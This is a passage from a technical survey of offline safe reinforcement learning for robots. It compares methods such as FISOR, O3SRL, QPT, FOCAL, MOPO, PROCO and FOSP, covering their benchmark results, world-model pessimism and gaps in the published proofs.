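Here $A_r$ is the amount by which an action's reward value exceeds $V_r(s)$, $A_h$ is the amount by which its danger exceeds $V_h(s)$, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how strongly the weights favour the better actions. In a feasible state, actions that lead out of the feasible region get no weight, and the policy copies the most rewarding of the rest. In an infeasible state, the policy copies the least dangerous actions regardless of reward. In the example above, the policy therefore loses some reward because of the mistaken classification, but it still prefers the safe action.

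Because $h$ takes only two values in benchmark data, the critic can distinguish actions by how likely a violation is and how soon it comes, but not by how severe it is, such as whether a collision is light or hard. If the log contains no violations, $h$ is −1 everywhere and every state looks feasible.

FISOR represents the policy with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can learn to go left or right without averaging the two. At run time, the policy draws 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger. This favours actions whose danger is underestimated, as in the ten-action example, but the candidates come from a model of logged behaviour, so the data should cover them better.

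### How FISOR performed

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. They set the cost limit at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other simulators, well below the usual limits. They trained each method three times per task and ran each trained policy for 20 episodes. They normalised the scores so that a cost of 1 equals the limit, a reward of 0 matches the worst trajectory in the log, and a reward of 1 matches the best.

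FISOR was the only one of the seven methods whose average cost was below the limit on all 26 tasks. CPQ's average cost was more than ten times the limit on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It was within the limit on the driving tasks, but its average reward there, −0.06, was lower than that of the worst logged trajectory.

FISOR is designed to prevent all violations, but its average cost rounded to zero on only seven of the 26 tasks. On a task where a car-like robot pushes a box, its average cost was 0.89 times the limit, or about nine units per episode.

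Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each one contributed. Without the separate goal for infeasible states, the policy exceeded the limit on five of six navigation tasks, reaching 3 to 6.5 times the limit. The trained policies evidently do enter states that the critic classifies as infeasible, and they need to have learned how to get out. Replacing the diffusion model with a single bell-shaped distribution also pushed five of the six tasks over the limit.

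Other groups got less consistent results when they ran FISOR. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the published code on eight of the original BulletSafetyGym tasks, with the same cost limit of 5. FISOR exceeded the limit on two of them, once by a factor of 2.5. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on 38 tasks with a limit of 10, and it exceeded the limit on five. None of those five was among the original 26 tasks, and on two of them the cost was more than ten times the limit.

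CPQ's results varied even more between research groups. It exceeded the limit on six of eight BulletSafetyGym tasks in tests by Zheng and colleagues. On the same eight tasks, it exceeded the limit on three in tests by Chemingui and colleagues and on none in tests by Hu and colleagues, who used the looser limit. A single table of results is therefore weak evidence that any of these methods is safe on a new task.

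### Newer methods and the price of a strict limit

Chemingui and colleagues cap the average cost. Their method, O3SRL, combines reward and cost into one number, using a weight $\lambda$ that acts as the Lagrange multiplier. It chooses $\lambda$ from five fixed values to avoid re-estimating the current policy's cost every time the multiplier is updated. After every ten training steps, it updates the probability of choosing each value, using a standard algorithm for repeated choices between uncertain options.

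O3SRL's average cost was within the limit of 5 on all eight tasks, but some of the individual policies were unsafe. On a task in which a drone has to fly fast, the mean cost over three training runs was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs cannot be negative, so two of the runs must have had costs near zero and the third a cost of about twice the limit.

Hu and colleagues also cap the average cost. Their method, QPT, trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next logged action from the recent history and a requested total reward and cost. Training also uses critics, which estimate reward and cost, to favour better actions. When the policy runs, the transformer generates actions for several requests, and QPT uses the critics to choose the one with the highest estimated reward among those within the cost budget.

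QPT stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks. However, Hu and colleagues chose the reported figures in a way that makes every method look somewhat better. When a method had configurations within the limit, they reported the one with the highest reward in evaluation. Someone with only a log would have to run the candidate policies in the real environment to make that choice.

Keswani and colleagues keep FISOR's division into feasible and infeasible states but train the policy differently. They object to weighted imitation because its exponential weights magnify errors. With $\beta = 3$, for example, overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20. Their method, FOCAL, starts from the logged action and shifts it slightly to increase the critic's estimate of reward in feasible states, or to reduce its estimate of danger in infeasible ones. A penalty on the size of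 the shift keeps the result close to the logged action. At run time, the policy also samples from a narrower range of typical actions as the state nears the edge of the feasible region.

FOCAL is also faster: it took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, including the simulation, while FISOR's diffusion model took about 18. FOCAL stayed within the limits on all 26 tasks it was tested on, but Keswani and colleagues note that filtering actions with a learned critic doesn't eliminate violations.

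All of these methods were tested on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, which allows a rough comparison. Costs in the table are units per episode.

| Method and source of results | Training goal | Cost limit | Mean reward | Mean cost | Tasks over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ, Zheng and colleagues | Average cost under a limit | 5 | 0.32 | 26.4 | 6 |
| FISOR, Zheng and colleagues | No violations | 5 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0 |
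| FISOR, Chemingui and colleagues | No violations | 5 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 2 |
| O3SRL, Chemingui and colleagues | Average cost under a limit | 5 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 0 |
| FOCAL, Keswani and colleagues | No violations | 5 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0 |
| QPT, Hu and colleagues | Average cost under a limit | 10 | 0.62 | 6.0 | 0 |

QPT earns the most reward but uses much of its cost limit to do so. Chemingui and colleagues saw the same trade-off within a single method when they raised O3SRL's cost limit from 5 to 40. On a task where a ball-shaped robot has to move fast, the reward rose from 0.25 to 0.53 and the average cost per episode rose from zero to about 28.

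But a strict goal doesn't fully explain FISOR's low rewards. FOCAL has the same goal, and its reward was 0.54 to FISOR's 0.39, with only slightly higher cost. On the driving tasks, however, their rewards were about the same and FOCAL's cost was nearly three times as high, so FOCAL's advantage depends on the task.

No method in the table achieved zero cost on every task. Guo and colleagues, whose method caps average cost, list achieving zero violations offline as a problem that remains hard.

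### Fine-tuning on safe and unsafe examples

The methods so far train a policy from scratch. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes a policy that already earns high rewards but does not account for safety. It uses 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories from the log, with no new experience from the real environment or a world model.

PREFINE adapts direct preference optimization, a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. In each state of a safe trajectory, it treats the logged action as the better choice $a^+$ and an action sampled from the current policy as the worse choice $a^-$. For unsafe trajectories the roles are reversed. It then compares the new policy $\pi_\theta$ with the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

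$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}$$

The loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before fine-tuning the two policies are identical, so $\Delta = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. If the new policy makes the better action twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$. On safe trajectories, a second term rewards the policy for imitating the logged action.

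The pairs are unreliable because an action sampled from the policy may be as safe as the logged one. On a simulated running task, Verma and colleagues found contradictory cost labels in about 70% of the comparisons early in training and about 62% later. The imitation term limits the damage. When they removed it, the policy became overly cautious and its reward collapsed within the first 10,000 steps.

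Across 12 DSRL tasks, fine-tuning reduced the average cost from 5.7 times the limit to 0.36 times. Eleven of the policies were then within the limit, and the twelfth exceeded it by 23%. The average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, although Verma and colleagues describe the original performance as retained. One running task lost no reward, while the ball-shaped robot's task lost more than half. Still, the method is useful when someone already has a capable policy and cannot collect more data, because it greatly reduces cost with 120 trajectories and about an hour and a half of computing.

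### Are these policies too timid?

Critics of this approach say that it produces policies that avoid violations by doing very little and cannot go beyond their data. The benchmark results partly support this criticism. On a simulated swimming task, FISOR had no violations but earned slightly less reward than the worst logged trajectory. CPQ also had no violations on a task with a four-legged robot, but its reward was far below the worst in the log.

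Hu and colleagues reply that a policy can stay close to the log without repeating any one trajectory by stitching together safe segments, including some from trajectories that later became unsafe. QPT was designed to do this, and its average reward on the driving tasks was 0.71, compared with 0.36 for a policy that imitated only safe trajectories. They also argue that caution should be adjustable after training. QPT takes the cost limit as an input, so an operator can loosen it without retraining, and in their tests reward rose when the limit was loosened.

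This reply answers the criticism that these methods are too cautious better than the criticism that they depend on the data. Some of the caution in earlier methods came from how they trained the policy, and newer methods have reduced it. But stitching needs logged segments that meet in similar states, and loosening the cost limit gives the learner no information about what an untried action would do. If a shortcut is safe but nobody took it, as in environment A, the log contains no evidence for choosing it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a small log can hurt FISOR's performance and suggest extending the method with experience from the real environment.

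## Training further inside the world model only

A world model can provide experience that the log lacks. The policy can start from a logged state and try an action the operator never took, and the model predicts where the robot arm will go. It may predict that a fast move to the left would hit an obstacle, even if the log contains no such crash. Because the attempt is simulated, it can't hurt anyone or break anything, and the policy can repeat it millions of times.

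*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this kind of training can make a policy do better than the behaviour in its log. The researchers took records of a simulated two-legged robot learning to run and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping. The best logged attempt scored 1,809 under the new rewards. Methods that stay close to the log averaged 1,070 at best, while a policy that practised in a learned model averaged 4,017. Yu and colleagues point out that every logged transition helps to train a world model, even when rewards are rare. The same applies to costs, because every step in the robot arm's log shows how the arm moves, even if it records no collision.

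But the world model learns from the same log, so it cannot distinguish environment A from environment B either. Training then favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, just as it favours actions that a critic overrates. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) calls this model exploitation. In its example, a maze-solving agent reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven because the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through a wall. A robot arm could learn to sweep through an obstacle in the same way.

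### Making the model pessimistic

MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. If the bound is correct and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its true return, so good performance under the penalty carries over to reality. In the theory, $\lambda$ is $\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 for rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. With that value, an error bound of 0.01 at one step cancels almost all of the maximum reward.

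For cost, the penalty is added, $\tilde c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \lambda\, u(s,a)$, and the same argument shows that the true cost cannot exceed the penalised cost. This bound is also loose. With $\lambda = 99$, an error bound of only 0.001 at every step adds about 10 to the discounted total cost.

Nobody knows a true upper bound for a neural network's errors. MOPO trains several networks, each of which predicts a next state and a standard deviation, and uses the largest standard deviation as $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they let the user choose $\lambda$. The penalty still made a large difference in a second task, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees although in the log it ran straight ahead. Training in the model gave an average score of 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it.

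*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stopping rule instead. It divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$, and unknown ones. A rollout that enters an unknown pair moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step. In practice, as Jeen explains, a pair counts as unknown when several networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. MOPO lets a policy cross a short uncertain stretch if the reward beyond it is high enough, but MOReL stops the rollout as soon as it enters an unknown pair.

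Kidambi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a policy's return in the pessimistic model can exceed its true return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 19,800$\alpha$ plus a term for errors in the starting states. Since returns lie between −100 and 100, the bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.01.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates for neural networks are too unreliable for either purpose. Their method puts the pessimism into the critic by minimising

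$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \text{the usual training error}$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of imagined state-action pairs, $D$ is the log and $\beta$ sets the strength. The first term lowers the values of imagined pairs and the second raises those of logged pairs. Where imagined and logged pairs resemble each other, the two effects largely cancel, so the critic ends up pessimistic mainly about pairs that occur only in imagination.

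These three methods address rewards only. Each has a natural counterpart for costs.

| Method | Change for reward | Matching change for cost |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Subtract an uncertainty penalty | Add the penalty |
| MOReL | End the rollout in unknown regions and charge a negative reward from then on | End the rollout and charge the maximum cost from then on |
| COMBO | Lower the estimated reward of imagined pairs | Raise the estimated cost of imagined pairs |

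Changing the sign everywhere is not always enough. COMBO's second term would then lower the estimated cost of logged pairs, which is undesirable when the log contains few violations. Stopping rules need similar care. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in unreliable regions much as MOReL does, but gives zero reward afterwards instead of a large negative one. A cost version that assigned zero cost after a rollout ended would make leaving the known region look safe.

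All of these methods have settings that are hard to choose using only logged data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains a policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, with a MOPO-style penalty weighted by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ worked well. At 2 or above, the policy became too cautious, and at 0.5 or below, it earned high rewards in imagination by exploiting model errors. A high imagined reward therefore doesn't identify a good setting. Yu and colleagues note that earlier work often chose such settings by running policies in the real environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. For COMBO, they instead pick the setting with the smallest difference between the values of imagined and logged pairs.

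Training inside a world model also needs a varied log. On a simulated walking task, where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 an expert's, MOPO scored 18 with a log from a single half-trained policy, while a method that stays close to the log scored 81. With a log that recorded many stages of training, MOPO scored 39 and the best method that stays close to the log scored 25. Yu and colleagues suspect that the first log contained too few different actions for the model to generalise well.

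### Why rollouts are short

Suppose each imagined step has a 2% chance of leaving the region where the model is reliable. The chance of having left it is 10% after 5 steps, 26% after 15 ($1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 0.26$), and 80% after the 80 steps of a full attempt with the robot arm.

Errors also build up inside that region, and Zidan and colleagues list this buildup among the persistent problems of world models. According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a model's error can spike at individual steps and doesn't always increase as a rollout moves away from the logged data. An uncertainty penalty has to detect these spikes wherever they occur.

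The usual remedy is to start many short rollouts from logged states instead of a few long ones from the beginning of the task. Some of these states come from late in the task, so even five-step rollouts can cover all its stages.

However, short rollouts can miss violations. In the earlier braking example, the car 8 metres from the wall hits it after 1.1 seconds. If each step lasts 0.05 seconds, the crash is 22 steps away, so a five-step rollout doesn't reach it. The critic can propagate the danger back to earlier states if the log includes crashes. Otherwise, neither the log nor the rollouts show that this state is dangerous.

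### Learning safety without logged violations

Logs often contain no violations when mistakes have serious consequences. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe operators who interrupt a robot just before it hits something. Such logs end in states where no collision has happened yet, but only because someone stepped in. FISOR would classify all of these states as feasible, because it can identify danger only from logged violations.

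Their method, PROCO, gets the missing information from a written safety rule and a world model:

1. Train seven networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, then keep the five with the lowest errors on held-out data.
2. Give a language model a description of the task, the sensors and the safety rule, and ask it to write a cost function as a short program. The instructions ask for a conservative function that also flags states close to a violation.
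3. Check the function on up to 100 unsafe samples, all of which it should flag, and on the safe log, where it should flag between 10% and 30% of states. If it fails, report the result to the language model and ask for a revision, up to a maximum of ten queries.
4. Start rollouts from logged states, add random noise to the policy's actions, and keep only the rollouts that the cost function marks as unsafe. The default length is a single step.
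5. Train a danger critic on these rollouts and on the log, after relabelling the log with the new cost function.

The checks in step 3 can change the cost function a lot. In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The language model's first program flagged the robot when it was within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, which covered only 2% of the safe log. The second program used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

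For imagined transitions, the danger critic uses the worst prediction among the five networks:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} V_h(s')\Big\}$$

Here $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of predicted next states, and the rest of the update is the same as FISOR's. If four networks predict next states with a danger of −0.8 and the fifth predicts one with a danger of 3, the update uses 3.

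PROCO uses the imagined data only for the danger critic. The reward critic learns from the log, and the policy learns by imitating logged actions, with weights that depend on both critics. The policy therefore cannot gain imagined reward by exploiting the model's errors, but unlike the jumping robot, it also cannot learn a new skill in the model.

### Results with violations removed from the log

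Xue and colleagues used 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 12 in navigation and 5 in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They deleted the unsafe data from each log, keeping only 100 unsafe samples to check the cost function. They added PROCO to FISOR and to two other offline methods, CAPS and LSPC. The table shows costs as multiples of the cost limit, which is 10 units per episode.

| Method | Mean cost | Tasks within limit | Mean reward |
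|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 4.44 | 0 | 0.36 |
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.60 | 15 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 1 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.69 | 12 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 2 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 1.44 | 8 | 0.19 |

Removing violations from the log did not make imitation safe. FISOR stayed within its limits in its original tests but exceeded the limit on every task here. With PROCO, FISOR's average cost fell from 107 to 6 units per episode, but its mean reward also fell by 72%.

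Some of the lost reward came from behaviour that the safety rule forbids, such as running too fast. But on two tasks where a car-like robot must press buttons, the combined method earned no more than the worst logged trajectory, so the robot stayed fairly safe by achieving almost nothing. The trade-off was better on the four-legged running task, where cost fell from more than ten times the limit to zero and the policy kept about half its reward.

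Xue and colleagues also tested restoring the deleted unsafe data. With 10% restored, FISOR's average cost was still about seven times the limit, while the version with PROCO stayed at about 0.75. With all of it restored, PROCO still reduced violations but gave up some reward, so plain FISOR became a reasonable choice for someone who cares more about reward. PROCO's cost rose moderately as they restored more unsafe data, probably because its policy had more unsafe actions to imitate.

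### How much the world model contributed

Xue and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. These are averages over the same 17 tasks.

| Version of FISOR with PROCO | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No world model, only the relabelled log | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Log not relabelled | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| No added noise in rollouts | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| No request for a conservative cost function | 1.51 | 0.17 |
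| No checks on the cost function | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Imagined data used for all critics and the policy | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Relabelling the log with the conservative cost function, without any world model, reduced FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, so most of the improvement did not require imagined experience. Adding the world model cut the remaining cost by about half and raised the number of tasks within the limit from 7 to 15.

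The last row is the closest test of training entirely inside the model. Using imagined data for reward and for the policy barely changed the cost but cut the remaining reward by almost two thirds. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to accumulated model errors, which make the reward estimates unreliable.

Rollout length had a larger effect. Mean cost was 0.60 with one-step rollouts, 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five. The increase came entirely from the navigation tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 with one step to 6.18 with five. All five running tasks stayed within the limit at both lengths. Xue and colleagues say this is because the model predicts a robot's own movements more accurately than it predicts readings from sensors that detect surrounding objects.

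Errors made the policy less safe, even though PROCO always uses the worst prediction, which would seem to make the policy more cautious. One possible reason is that too many false alarms make the critic useless for choosing actions. If the critic classifies nearly every state as infeasible, its ranking of the logged actions may reflect the model's errors more than the real danger.

### What the theorems guarantee

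Xue and colleagues prove three results about the danger critic. The strongest assumes that every infeasible state leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps, whatever the policy does. It also assumes that the ensemble is calibrated, which here means that the true next state is always among its predictions. One of the imagined branches must then follow the true path and reach the violation. Taking the worst branch can only raise the estimate, so for every action in an infeasible state

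$$Q_h(s,a) \ge h_{\min} + \gamma^{H^*}(h_{\max} - h_{\min})$$

where $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ are the values of $h$ for safe and unsafe states. With FISOR's usual values of −1 and 25 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is positive for any $H^*$ up to 324, so the critic recognises every infeasible state.

Xue and colleagues concede that real models are rarely this accurate. The proof also branches on every network's prediction at every step, which gives nearly ten million branches for five networks and ten steps, whereas PROCO normally simulates one step. The theorem doesn't limit false alarms, so a critic that classified every state as infeasible would satisfy it.

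A second theorem allows for errors. Suppose the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability at each step. After $t$ steps it may have misplaced up to $t\delta$, so the guarantee weakens the further away the violation is. With the same values of $h$ and $\gamma$, and a violation that is certain to happen, the estimate is sure to be positive if $\delta$ is below about 0.96 for a violation one step away, but only if it is below 0.05 for one 20 steps away. This is why PROCO uses a conservative cost function: flagging states near a violation shortens the distance that the model has to predict. (Xue and colleagues define $\delta$ by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A divergence of $\delta$ can misplace up to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of the probability, so their stated bound is too optimistic for small errors.)

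The third theorem makes no assumption about the model's accuracy. For every logged state, adding PROCO either keeps the danger estimate at least as high as before or makes it positive, so PROCO should never make a dangerous state look safe if the original method had flagged it. The theorem only compares PROCO with the original method and does not limit violations. FISOR flags no danger in a log without violations, so being at least as cautious as FISOR guarantees very little there.

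The proof also has a gap because it treats $V_h$ as a quantile, while the method computes an expectile. A positive quantile stays positive when one positive value replaces another, but an expectile can change sign because it depends on how large the values are. In the earlier example, danger values of 20, 20 and −1 gave a positive expectile of 2.8. Replacing both 20s with 0.1 leaves all three signs the same but makes the expectile negative, so a state that looked infeasible now looks feasible.

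In Xue and colleagues' experiments, adding PROCO made some policies less safe on individual tasks. Measured as a multiple of the limit, LSPC's cost rose from zero to 2.08 on a two-legged walking task and from 2.19 to 5.86 on a hopping task. CAPS's cost rose from 0.39 to 2.83 on the walking task. Xue and colleagues conclude from the third theorem that PROCO will not make a policy less safe by underestimating danger, but the theorem covers danger estimates in logged states, and these costs depend on what the policy did when it ran.

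PROCO also needs sensor readings from which a program can calculate the cost. Xue and colleagues say that it cannot yet learn from camera images, which rules out the robot arm described earlier. The written rule defines which states count as unsafe, which a log without violations does not show. The world model still has to predict which actions lead to those states.

### Practising robot skills in imagination

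Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025), in *DiWA*, train a policy much more fully inside a world model. They first record a person moving a robot arm without a particular task, and train a world model similar to Dreamer's on the recordings. They then train a policy to imitate 50 demonstrations of a skill, such as opening a drawer. A classifier, trained on the demonstrations to recognise success, supplies the reward. Finally, they train the policy further for millions of imagined steps while the world model stays fixed. An extra term in the training objective keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitation, to limit how much it exploits the world model's errors.

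In the CALVIN simulator, with six hours of recordings, the average success rate over eight skills rose from 55% to 84%. A comparison method that used the same image encoder but practised directly in the simulator needed about 2.5 million steps in total to reach the same success rates. On a real robot arm, Chandra and colleagues used four hours of recordings and tested three skills: opening a drawer, closing it and pushing a slider. Success rates on all three improved substantially after two million imagined steps.

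These results show that practice inside a model can improve a real robot's skills, at least when the recordings are plentiful. The simulated recordings contained about 500,000 steps, roughly 30 times as many as the arm's log in the earlier example. But Chandra and colleagues measured only success and recorded no safety cost, so a policy that knocks something over while opening the drawer would count as successful. They describe the method as safer because the robot doesn't move during fine-tuning.

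Chandra and colleagues warn that a policy can improve in the world model without improving on the robot, so someone has to test intermediate versions on the real system to see which ones work. They also note that because the model is fixed, its errors persist throughout training, and they suggest combining offline training with limited real interaction to correct them.

### Correcting the model with human judgement

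RENEW tries to correct a world model without new experience from the environment. It shows a person two imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic. The question has to be about realism because someone judging success might prefer the agent that walks through the wall, since it reaches the goal sooner. Training then adjusts the model so that it gives the preferred transition $\sigma^0$ a higher probability than the rejected one $\sigma^1$. Its loss for each comparison is

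$$-\log \text{logistic}\big(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0) - \ell_\theta(\sigma^1)\big)$$

where $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $\sigma$.

Each answer provides little information. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that training a model from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that of training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and asks mostly about states where several networks disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW's targeted questions improved the model, while evenly spread questions made it worse.

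A program that knew the true transitions answered all of these questions, so the experiments don't show how well people would answer them. The environments were small grid worlds and simple control problems. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty but not safety costs, and did not test whether policies trained in the repaired models behaved better. They aim to correct obvious errors, such as an object passing through a solid wall. If the model predicted that a robot arm would clear an obstacle by two millimetres, most people would find this realistic, even if the real arm would touch the obstacle.

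## Fine-tuning in the real environment with a world model

No log covers every obstacle a robot may meet. The arm described earlier practised among green rectangular blocks, but someone may later put a block of another shape in its way. A world model trained on the old log has no data about the new block, so practising inside that model can't teach the arm to avoid it. Cao and colleagues argue that the policy therefore has to keep learning in the real environment. Their method, FOSP, trains a world model and a policy on the log. The robot then acts, and FOSP adds each new attempt to the data and continues training.

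Every real attempt risks a collision, so Cao and colleagues use the world model to keep the number of attempts small. The arm moves the same way whatever surrounds it, so most of what the model learned from the log still holds, and a few new attempts may be enough to correct the rest. The policy can then practise in the corrected model without risking a collision. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, had already fine-tuned pretrained world models on real robots. They point out that even methods with world models otherwise need hours or days of interaction to learn a skill.

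### SafeDreamer, the method FOSP builds on

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, extend Dreamer with a cost decoder and a cost critic. Their method learns online, without a log. One version trains a policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps and penalises predicted cost with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term to the usual multiplier. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is

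$$\Psi = \lambda\,\Delta + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\Delta^2, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu\,\Delta$$

as long as $\lambda + \mu\Delta$ is not negative. Otherwise $\lambda$ returns to zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 1$, an excess of 2 adds a penalty of about 2 and an excess of 4 adds about 8. The quadratic term thus makes large violations expensive before the multiplier has had time to grow.

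Two other versions plan at every step. They sample many action sequences, predict the reward and cost of each in the world model, and search further around the most rewarding sequences that stay within the cost limit. If too few sequences qualify, they rank all the sequences by cost alone. The robot then carries out the first action of the resulting plan. Planning takes more time than running a trained policy.

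Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, with two million steps of online training per task. The version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe method that also uses a world model, with 94.3% less cost. In these tasks, the robots start in a safe place and could keep their cost at zero by standing still, so a low cost is impressive only if the reward is also high. Huang and colleagues also note that training every task from scratch takes a lot of resources, and suggest pretraining the world model on offline data.

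### Training the critics on the log

FOSP follows that suggestion, using a log from a single task. Each update takes 64 sequences of 16 logged steps. The world model generates 15 imagined steps from each of these 1,024 logged steps, so every update adds 15,360 imagined steps to the 1,024 real ones.

A value function $V$ then learns by expectile regression, as in implicit Q-learning:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\kappa - \mathbf{1}\{Q(\hat s,\hat a) < V(\hat s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(\hat s,\hat a) - V(\hat s)\big)^2\Big]$$

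Here $\kappa = 0.8$ plays the role of $\tau$ in the earlier formula, and the hats mark imagined states and actions. Cao and colleagues call this step in-sample optimization, but the name doesn't fit the formula, because FOSP's policy proposes the actions and they need not appear in the log. In implicit Q-learning, the actions in this loss come from the log.

In the earlier example, a state has three logged actions worth 2, 4 and 9, and an unlogged fourth action that the critic wrongly values at 20. With $\kappa = 0.8$ and only the logged actions in the loss, $V$ is 7. If the policy proposes all four equally often, $V$ rises to about 13.6. The overestimate then enters the critic's targets, which implicit Q-learning was designed to prevent.

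The critic's loss has an imagined part and a logged part:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(\hat s^h,\hat a^h) - R^h\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2\Big]$$

The target $R^h$ mixes the rewards predicted over the rest of the rollout with values from $V$. The world model predicts rewards poorly early in training, so Cao and colleagues add the second term, which trains the critic on rewards recorded in the log. This term limits the damage from bad predictions, but it still uses $V$ for everything after the first step.

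The cost critic and cost value function learn in the same way. If they also use $\kappa = 0.8$, the cost value moves towards the highest cost estimates among the actions that the policy proposes. Overestimating an imagined action's cost then makes a state look too dangerous, which is safer than underestimating the danger.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

FOSP also needs to know which states are dangerous. It takes its measure from Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who define

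$$\varphi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_t\ \mathbf{1}\{s_t \text{ is a violation}\}\Big], \qquad s_0 = s$$

On a single trajectory, the maximum is 1 if any violation occurs and 0 otherwise. Its average over trajectories is the probability of at least one violation. A network learns this probability by working backwards from recorded violations:

$$\varphi(s) \leftarrow \max\big\{\mathbf{1}\{s \text{ is a violation}\},\ \gamma\,\varphi(s')\big\}$$

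The discount factor makes distant violations look less likely than they are. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that is certain to lead to a crash gets an estimate of 0.82 if the crash is 20 steps away and 0.37 if it is 100 steps away.

Let $u = 1 - \varphi$ be the estimated chance of staying safe. FOSP's policy should maximise

$$u\,V^r(s) - (1-u)\,V^c(s)$$

while keeping $V^c(s) = 0$ and staying close to the logged behaviour. Where violations are unlikely, the policy mainly pursues reward, and where they are likely, it mainly reduces cost. FISOR makes a similar division but switches abruptly from one goal to the other at the edge of the feasible region. A gradual change makes sense when outcomes are random, because almost every state then carries some risk.

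Ganai and colleagues minimise total future cost in dangerous states because an earlier method, which minimised the worst future violation, did not always bring the policy back to safety. The earlier method does not reward a policy for ending a collision early if the worst violation stays the same. They prove that, under certain assumptions, minimising total cost returns the policy to the feasible region whenever that is possible.

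FOSP's own definition of $u$ is inconsistent. One version of the paper introduces it as the chance of a violation and later as the chance of avoiding one. The conference version keeps to the chance of a violation in its main text and swaps $u$ and $1-u$ in the formulas, which leaves the goal unchanged. But its appendix gives the training target as

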